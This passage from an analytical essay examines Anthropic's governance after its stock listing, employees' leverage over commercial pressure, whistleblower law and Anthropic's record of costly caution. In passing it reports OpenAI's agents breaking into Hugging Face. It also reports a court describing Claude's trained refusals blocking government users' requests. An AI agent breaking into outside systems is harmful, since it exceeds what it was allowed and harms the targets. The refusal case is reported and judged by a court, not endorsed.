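| Employees | No share class of their own | Vote if the committee and the Trust disagree about the designated director |

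The founders gained the most, and outside investors lost the most. When Anthropic was private, the Trust's critics worried most that investors who disliked its decisions could combine to get rid of it. Investors can no longer do that, but in return the Trust lost sole control of the seat that gives it a majority.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three general directors without the founders' 50.1%. The board will split into three groups with three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two elections to replace most of the board. The Trust will continue, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The Trust's power over the founders may therefore be weakest in the next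 few years, when Anthropic expects AI to start speeding up AI development.

### Does the structure protect the mission?

Anthropic argues for Class F on the grounds that the founders will protect the mission from the stock market. The company called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw. It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Seven people share the Class F power, so no founder can use it alone. The Jerusalem Post contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the control.

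This protection only covers pressure that comes through shareholders' votes. A fund that wants faster releases can't elect new directors, and a hostile bidder can't buy control, but customers can still leave for a rival and suppliers can still offer worse terms. Class F also protects whatever the founders decide, so if they conclude that a quick release is best for humanity, it protects that decision as much as it would protect a delay. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, by NPR's figures, and would be worth about $4 billion after the promised donations. The founders would still be rich if caution lowered the share price, but they could lose a lot of money.

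The rules support Tallarita's warning about an alliance, since founders and employees together could win the dispute over the designated director and might be able to dissolve the Trust. But the Trust would be in a much stronger position if the two groups disagreed. Employees are therefore the most likely swing voters in a serious dispute, and the trustees would need to persuade both them and the directors.

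Jesse Fried objects to guardians whom investors can't dismiss. He told Fortune that giving Ben & Jerry's directors such protection was "an ill-considered arrangement". If he is right, a company should appoint guardians only if someone can dismiss them, and the Trust's weakness helps make it workable. Investors can put money into Anthropic knowing that the trustees can't ruin it over a cause that nobody else at the company supports.

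But the listing moved Anthropic away from Fried's ideal. Before it, a large enough group of shareholders could get rid of the Trust. Now they also need the consent of seven founders, who, like the trustees, don't answer to them. Unlike the trustees, the founders own about a tenth of the company, so they lose money if its value collapses. That gives them a reason to stop the Trust from acting recklessly, but it might also lead them to block something necessary.

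Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership largely supports him. Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as covering AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Stubbs, a scientist used to judging technical evidence about security, probably comes closest. Trustees who mostly choose directors may not need to understand every test. But in a dispute about a model, they would have to decide whether the founders were misreading the test results, and the founders know far more about AI than they do.

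The trustees could hire advisers or choose directors with the missing knowledge. So far they have chosen people with experience running large organizations. Narasimhan also has relevant experience from the drug industry, where a company can spend years testing a product before being allowed to sell it. He and Liddell still have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge how dangerous a model is.

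As of early December 2026, no public dispute has tested these arrangements. There are no reports that the trustees have removed a director or opposed the founders over a release. They may have influenced decisions privately, and a Trust that chose its directors well might never need to remove one. But the seat that would have given the Trust's directors a majority became empty in May and was still empty in late October, while Anthropic prepared for the largest stock market listing in history. That is a small sign that the trustees didn't expect to need the majority soon, since they would otherwise have had good reason to fill the seat faster.

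## Do safety-motivated employees hold back commercial pressure?

Employees could decide a dispute between Anthropic's founders and trustees through their Class E votes, but they would have influence even without those votes. Few people can build frontier models, and every lab wants to hire them. A company that loses a leading researcher loses knowledge it can't quickly replace, often to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, which doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so a researcher who quits can soon start at another lab.

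OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and the board gave way. They used it to bring back a chief executive, though. The argument for safety-minded labs needs staff who would do as much to delay a dangerous model, and they have four ways to try:

| What staff can do | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Argue inside the company | Access to test results and managers who listen | Managers can overrule or dismiss them |
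| Refuse to do the work | Many people with rare skills acting together | Someone else, or an AI, does the work |
| Speak out | Legal protection and an outsider with the power to act | Secrecy agreements, lost pay, an audience that can't do anything |
| Leave | A company that suffers from the loss | The company keeps its less worried staff |

### Arguing inside the company

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that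 month that the team never received its promised share.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total by mid-2026. A safety team can lose computing without anyone deciding against safety, when a manager who is short of chips keeps giving them to the group with a launch date.

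OpenAI fired three other safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes jobs with a good deal of influence. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni was discussing industry-wide limits on models whose reasoning people can't monitor, including with board members and top executives. Jasmine Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three wrote that staff could raise concerns and disagree openly until the three of them were dismissed.

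OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he considered that communication part of his job. Wang had seen a sensitive email because she had access to an executive's inbox, and she said she had asked the company to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

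The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and safety researchers who talk to rivals and outside evaluators handle many of those secrets. But these researchers can't do that work without sharing information, so unclear rules give managers grounds to dismiss almost any of them. Korbak and colleagues worry that their former coworkers will now be afraid to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings.

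A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said the document he was accused of leaking was harmless and that a memo he had sent the board about weak security had contributed to the decision. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing.

### Refusing to do the work

Employees won one of their clearest victories at Google, an incumbent. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. So employees can object on ethical grounds and get managers to change course even at a company without a nonprofit parent or a public benefit charter.

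But Google gave up little money, because Maven was tiny compared with its advertising business. It also withdrew the promise about weapons in February 2025. Employees would find it much harder to refuse to help release a flagship model, because the company's revenue and the value of their own shares would depend on it. There seems to be no public case of staff at a frontier lab jointly refusing to train or release such a model.

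Employees' leverage may also shrink. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration documents to mean that its business plan depends on AI taking over the work of improving AI. A lab whose models do most of its research can keep operating after losing part of its staff. Employees could then have the least leverage when development is fastest and they have the most reason to object.

### Speaking out

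Until 2024, OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticize the company. Employees who signed its exit agreements promised never to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, left in spring 2024 without signing. He said the equity he risked losing was about 85% of his family's wealth.

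Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed such a penalty. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms and released former employees from the promise, except where it bound both sides. An agreement like this can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it, because few of them will risk most of their savings in the hope that it won't.

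Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter the following month called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI aren't yet illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks;
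- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss their concerns openly, within the limits of trade secrets;
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which says something about how safe they felt.

Former employees have had more success when they took what they knew to someone with legal power. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's challenge to OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. They argued that this control was central to the mission and had helped the company recruit people who wanted to work for humanity rather than shareholders. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that leaders had used OpenAI's Charter as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

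OpenAI dropped the plan less than a month later, but the attorneys general had their own reasons to object, so the brief was at most part of the cause. The brief did include a first-hand account of what the company had promised recruits, which outside critics couldn't provide.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and granted some of what the 2024 letter requested. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a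 catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who can't see the company's internal discussions.

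The act leaves large gaps. It doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper, a rival lab or a nonprofit evaluator, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify by themselves. The three researchers would have to show that they had also reported a serious enough danger inside the company, and that doing so contributed to their dismissal. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety might not be covered, even if they are the first to notice a problem.

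Anthropic's listing also gave its staff some federal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or a federal agency. Someone who believed the company had misled investors about its safety tests could rely on the act, but it wouldn't help an employee who objected to a release that the company had described honestly, however dangerous the model was.

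### The letters and resignations of 2026

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice presidents at Google and Meta, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signers were from OpenAI.

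The number of senior signers made the letter hard to dismiss, but their support also shows how little it threatened the companies. The signers wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but didn't ask their own employers to delay anything alone. OpenAI agreed with the idea, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". A letter that staff and executives can sign together may help companies coordinate, but it is weak evidence that the staff would resist those executives.

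Jacob Coxon was more confrontational. On September 8, after four months as a researcher at Anthropic, he announced that he had quit and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity. Shares usually vest over several years, so a recent hire gives up mostly future pay, but that pay could have been enormous because Anthropic was about to go public. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still working at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct", according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026).

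Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views and three senators from opposite political sides were working on the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon probably deserves less credit for the bill than this timing suggests, since Reuters reports that one of the three, Senate majority leader John Thune, was already working on it in July. Dozens of members of Congress called for action after the post, but Solender found little urgency among their leaders, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. New York's city council was quicker to invite Coxon, scheduling him for a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

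On September 12, four days after the post, Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the same commitment for his company that month. The July letter, Coxon's resignation and the break-in may all have contributed to these promises, and nobody can separate their effects. But the companies gave up far less by making these promises than they would have by withholding a model. By early October, Korbak and colleagues were worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to break its promise.

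### When the worried people leave

The most consequential departures came in late 2020, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with a different vision should go and carry it out. His group built a lab with its own safety rules, and later gave dissatisfied OpenAI staff somewhere to go, including Leike, who joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

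They also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and competition is the main reason both companies cite for not slowing down alone. OpenAI lost several people who had argued for caution. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the members who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that they would have complained most effectively had they stayed. Threatening to leave strengthens a complaint, but people who have left can no longer complain from inside.

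Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom would support delaying a risky model. One hundred of these supporters resign in protest, and the lab then hires 400 people, of whom 10% would support a delay. The lab now has 240 supporters among 1,300 employees, so their share has fallen from 30% to about 18% although nobody has changed their mind. The resignations alone lower the share to about 22%, and the hiring lowers it further. Because hiring can reduce the share of supporters by itself, a fast-growing company can become less cautious even if hardly anyone quits.

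This selection effect plausibly changed OpenAI after 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder, and Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left later that year, and OpenAI also closed Brundage's team. But the departures evidently didn't remove everyone who was worried, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter and the company still had safety researchers influential enough to talk to its board.

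If a safety-motivated researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI becomes less careful, but Anthropic may become more careful. Whether the public gains depends on which lab is more likely to build something dangerous and whether the researcher had any influence at OpenAI. Leike had reason to think he had little influence left there. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so no lab gained from his departure.

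Employees who stay may agree with those who leave. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, publicly supported Coxon and said that AI could kill everyone. That view is consistent with working for a company that builds AI if he thinks Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes disaster less likely, as its founders argue. But an employee who accepts that argument has a reason to support releases that keep the company ahead, so safety-motivated employees don't necessarily hold back commercial pressure.

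### Employees as superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees add to commercial pressure. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against greedy shareholders but turned their employees into superstakeholders by giving them large stakes.

These employees can find new jobs easily, so they share in the gains from a risky strategy without much fear of unemployment. The gains can come quickly. Buyers of OpenAI employees' shares valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024. When the board dismissed Altman between those sales, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing them at zero.

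The chapter presents its account of why the staff revolted as speculation. Many of them liked Altman, and the directors had given them no good explanation, so some would probably have signed the letter even without equity, but the money made signing much easier.

Anthropic's employees now have far more at stake. At the listing price of $83 a share, its 5,300 staff held about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). These figures exclude the seven founders. If a safety decision lowered the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper.

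Whether a delay would lower the price that much depends on how investors interpret it. A 5% fall would take $75 billion off a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the earlier estimate of revenue lost to a three-month delay was only $4.0 billion. If investors subtracted only that amount, the average employee would lose about $117,000. If they concluded that Anthropic's revenue and profits would stay 16% lower permanently, the average employee would lose about $7 million. Employees who want a delay therefore have a financial reason to insist that it is short and that the company explains it well.

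These sums are large, but so are the stock's ordinary movements. It fell 8.5% on its second day of trading (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), which cost the average employee about $4.4 million without any safety decision.

Employees' holdings also vary widely around the average. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports an investment firm's estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, hold at least $100 million each. They are 11% of the staff but hold at least $59.8 billion, over a quarter of the total. The other 4,702 therefore average at most $36.6 million. If the richest 598 hold $200 million each, which is only a guess, the rest average about $24 million, and many recent hires must have far less.

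In a 5% fall, an early employee with $100 million loses $5 million, more than twice the average loss, but still has $95 million. A recent hire with $2 million loses $100,000 and may have been counting on that money to buy a house. So the people who would lose the most dollars from a delay can also bear the loss most easily. Someone who never needs to work again can oppose a launch, or resign over it, without much hardship.

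Employees are gaining that freedom gradually. They could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The first 10% was worth about $4.4 million before tax to the average employee. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then, their wealth depends heavily on Anthropic's share price.

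The superstakeholder argument fits a young start-up better than it fits Anthropic today. Staff who own shares in a small company can gain a great deal from a gamble and have little to lose. Anthropic's staff also have a lot to lose, because a catastrophe caused by Claude could destroy most of the company's $1.5 trillion value. This should make them more careful about disasters that the public would blame on Anthropic. It gives them much less reason to prevent harms that nobody could trace to the company. Falling behind a competitor would also hurt the share price.

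Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, expects the money to affect the culture too. She told NPR that having so many multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

### Does giving the money away help?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that many of its people plan to give away some of their wealth. Canelakes writes that about half the staff take part in a program for donating equity. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's matching shares $53 billion. At that price, the employees' pledges cover roughly 9% of their equity. The founders have promised 80% of theirs, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the registration statement calls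 these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Giving away stock reduces employees' personal gain from a high share price, but they still have a reason to want one because the charities receive the stock. A 5% fall would cost the charities about $3.8 billion on the employees' pledges and the matching shares alone. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who called the expected donations a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. An employee who wants to save as many lives as possible may care more about the share price than one who wants to buy a second home.

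Anthropic's own giving also grows with the company's value. It has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. People who believe that AI could end humanity presumably won't trade safety for larger donations. But those who consider a particular risk small can now sincerely justify a faster launch as a way to help the poor.

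Careful hiring is another possible answer. According to Fore, Anthropic has increasingly tried to recruit people who care more about the work than the money. This was easier when joining meant taking a chance on a small company with unusual concerns. Now that the average stake is $44 million, many applicants have a financial reason to sound worried about AI, and an interviewer can't easily tell who means it.

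The motives of a few senior researchers may matter more than those of the average employee. These researchers see test results early, their managers can't easily replace them, and colleagues trust their technical judgment. If five of them said that a model wasn't ready, a board would have trouble ignoring them. Many joined when the company was small, so they probably include both its most committed staff and its richest. Sutskever's part in dismissing Altman shows that one senior person can start a confrontation, but that it can fail without the support of the rest of the staff.

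A lab could also tie employees' pay to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers share grants whose size depends on whether the company meets safety goals over about three years. Somebody would have to measure safety, and boards that have tied executives' pay to social goals have tended to choose targets the executives nearly always meet. The chapter therefore suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. Three years may also be too short, since a danger a researcher helps create today could appear long after the shares have vested.

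Paying more in cash would be simpler. Start-ups pay in shares largely because they have little money, but Anthropic has about $250 billion. However, a researcher who wants shares in a fast-growing lab can get them from a competitor.

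## When has Anthropic paid a price for caution, and when has it not?

Anthropic is the best available test of whether an independent lab will make sacrifices for caution. It has no older business, about $250 billion in cash, a public benefit charter, a trust that elects directors, and many staff who joined because they worried about AI. A lab with fewer of these advantages would presumably sacrifice less.

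In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought a safety-minded company would not do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a list of decisions from the past year that had been good for safety and "commercially costly to us", and wrote that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz (2026), who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Amodei's decisions cost the company a good deal, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

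### The Claude that stayed in the lab

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The following year, it explained in *Core views* that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating abilities that no public system had. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic began offering Claude a few months later, once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

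Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that became enormous. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts the company's revenue at about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and an annual rate of $10 billion by late 2025. Nobody can say how much faster it would have grown with an early start, since a tiny company might have struggled to serve millions of users. Its founders and first investors bore any financial loss from the delay, and a commercial motive for delaying is hard to find.

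Anthropic didn't know how much it was giving up when it delayed Claude's release. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that a chatbot could attract a million users in five days, and it is easier to give up an uncertain fortune than a known one. The delay probably did some good. People who would have used Claude had no similar product to use instead, so the race among chatbots started some months later than it might have. Anthropic joined the race after a rival started it.

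Dubach thinks Amodei gave up more to signal caution in November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered him the chief executive job or a merger and he declined both. This is a doubtful example of caution. OpenAI's staff were in revolt that week, so the job was worth less than it looked, and a merger would have put the field's leading models under managers the board considered more careful.

### Mythos and the biology filters

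In 2026 Anthropic delayed its Mythos model and limited who could use it, because of concerns about cyberattacks. By then it had paying customers and strong competitors, so this decision was much closer than the 2022 one to the dilemma in the argument for safety-minded labs. Anthropic lost sales, and customers went without the model, including some who could have used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

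The delay cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest. The company could still use Mythos in its own research. It was also short of computing power, so it might not have been able to serve everyone who wanted the model. A large cyberattack carried out with Claude would also have frightened the businesses that provide most of its revenue. Meanwhile, its older models sold well enough for revenue to more than double in the second quarter.

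The Commerce Department then took part of the decision away from Anthropic. In June it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Since that order, outsiders haven't been able to tell how much of Anthropic's restraint is voluntary.

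Amodei's other example of a safeguard that costs sales is filtering questions about biology. He wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people with dangerous biology, and had blocked what may have been attempts to develop weapons. Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive". Filters that strict inevitably turn away some honest scientists, who lose time. Anthropic loses sales when they take their work to another company, and these losses continue for as long as the filters are on.

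These filters are better evidence in favor of independent labs than they may seem. The incumbents' fear of embarrassment did little to protect the public from dangers that are hard to see and trace. Anthropic looked for such a danger and accepted a regular loss of business to reduce it. Self-interest could still explain much of this, because a company whose model helped cause an epidemic would probably not survive.

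### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

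Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Department of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

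The $200 million contract was worth roughly 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which its reported growth rates imply was about $4.7 billion. The designation had a wider effect because it also barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Many of America's largest companies do such work, and some could have dropped Claude altogether to be safe. Anthropic also hoped to go public later that year, and a fight with the government could have worried investors.

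Anthropic's sales don't seem to have suffered much, since they grew by 144% in the quarter after the designation. But Amodei couldn't have known that in February. He faced an explicit demand, with a deadline, from a powerful customer, and no rival had promised to refuse as well. Of all the decisions on his list, this one comes closest to knowingly accepting a large cost alone.

Anthropic also gained admiration, which helps a company that competes for scarce researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, as did a group calling itself Values-Led Investors. But it's hard to believe that admiration was the main motive, because Anthropic could have impressed recruits while giving up much less.

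The refusal was also narrow, because Anthropic ruled out two uses of its model but was still willing to do military work. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, part of the same department, to conduct offensive cyber operations. The refusal put revenue at risk, but it did not slow Anthropic's research, so the company gave up no ground to rivals.

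The litigation has split because the department relied on two separate legal designations. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Dubach). The San Francisco case ended in August with a ruling that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

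In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and not for supporting AI regulation. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement over an overseas military operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

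The exclusion stands for now, but on October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, and there seems to have been no news since.

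If the ruling survives, labs will have more to lose by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Katsas treated Anthropic's ability to make Claude refuse as part of the risk. Any lab that trains its models this way has the same ability, and a government that wants a model to obey can buy from a lab that promises it will. A lab would face this problem even if all five of the argument's premises were true, because corporate law can't stop a customer from retaliating, though it may permit directors to refuse that customer.

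### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what anyone else did.

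Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Critics complain that the earlier revisions removed a commitment to plan for pauses, dropped a promise to define each level's safeguards before training models at the level below, and weakened protections against theft by insiders. The third version, published in early 2026, changed the central promise. Calvin complains that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about a model's risks. Dubach cites a report in *TIME* that the company had replaced its flagship pledge with a non-binding framework, which it said "can and will change". *TIME* also reported that under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

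Suppose Anthropic were in third place and found that it couldn't make its next model safe enough. The 2023 policy would have required it to stop, but the 2026 policy lets it continue because two rivals are ahead and would gain if it stopped. If Anthropic were in first place, the new promise would apply only if its own leaders agreed that it was first and that the danger was great enough.

Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the main reason was that its competitors weren't holding back. Amodei told Calvin that the policy needed flexibility. There is a serious case for both points. The people who wrote the first version had to guess which abilities would matter years later, and a rigid rule based on a bad guess could stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. A pause could also leave the public worse off if customers moved to a less careful company.

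But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. A company can easily promise to accept a loss if it can withdraw the promise before the loss occurs. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the old rules would have forced a pause in 2026. If they would have, the revision saved the company several billion dollars and exposed the public to the extra risk.

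Calvin also objects to a second document, the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's new AI law. He says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, although Anthropic expects much of the danger to arise there as AI does more of the work of improving AI. As at OpenAI, the state can enforce this document but not the company's stronger one. Amodei defends the framework on grounds of flexibility too.

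By Calvin's account, Anthropic was the first company to write such an alternative, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, rivals can adopt Anthropic's looser practices as easily as its strict ones. However, Dubach warns against assuming that similar safety frameworks spread by imitation, because companies under the same regulatory pressure may arrive at them separately. OpenAI may therefore not have copied Anthropic, and the same doubt applies to Anthropic's claim that its original RSP inspired the rest of the industry.

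### Money from the Gulf and a place at the frontier

Amodei has written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian governments can't overpower them. In a message to employees that leaked in July 2025, he explained why Anthropic would nevertheless seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and conceded that the hope of future investment could give such investors "soft power". He proposed to see how much money Anthropic could get without conditions and then "hold firm if they ask" for any. Qatar's state investment fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

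Refusing this money would have been cautious but costly, and Anthropic chose to take it. The company could reply that these investors got no control, and that a lab without enough capital could not do its work. Since the listing it has needed their money much less, so refusing it should now be easier.

Anthropic has been stricter about China. Amodei's list includes refusing to sell to companies based there, which loses Anthropic sales, and supporting American limits on exports of advanced chips. That support led to a public quarrel with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who can affect how many chips Anthropic gets. Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic shares in November suggests the quarrel did no lasting damage. Export limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them fits both its beliefs and its business interests.

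An older complaint is that Anthropic advanced the frontier after giving the impression that it wouldn't. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to push AI capabilities forward. Another person who talked with Amodei in 2022 understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but sell only second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than anything its rivals offered. Some employees have said that the company was trying to hold back at the time but never had an explicit policy of doing so.

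No public document contains the promise, and with only private conversations as evidence, it would be unfair to say Anthropic broke it. But investors and possibly recruits acted on the impression those conversations gave, and Anthropic did little to announce that its approach had changed.

Amodei now defends the opposite approach. He told Calvin that Anthropic can do far more to raise other companies' standards from the frontier than from behind it. Calvin's first four charges concern Anthropic's efforts to stay there. The company has a team designing its own chips, has made computing deals worth $500 billion, says that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei calls this ordinary business that began before he asked the industry to slow down. That is true, but critics object that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary business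 in the matters that set the pace of the AI race.

Calvin also quotes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei said that this could have been handled better, and he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, Anthropic could fall a little behind without losing its purpose, but the first Claude is the only clear case of it choosing to fall behind.

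### What has Anthropic asked lawmakers for?

A law that slows every lab hurts Anthropic less than slowing down alone would. Lobbying should therefore be one of the easier ways for it to act on its beliefs, but its lobbying record is mixed.

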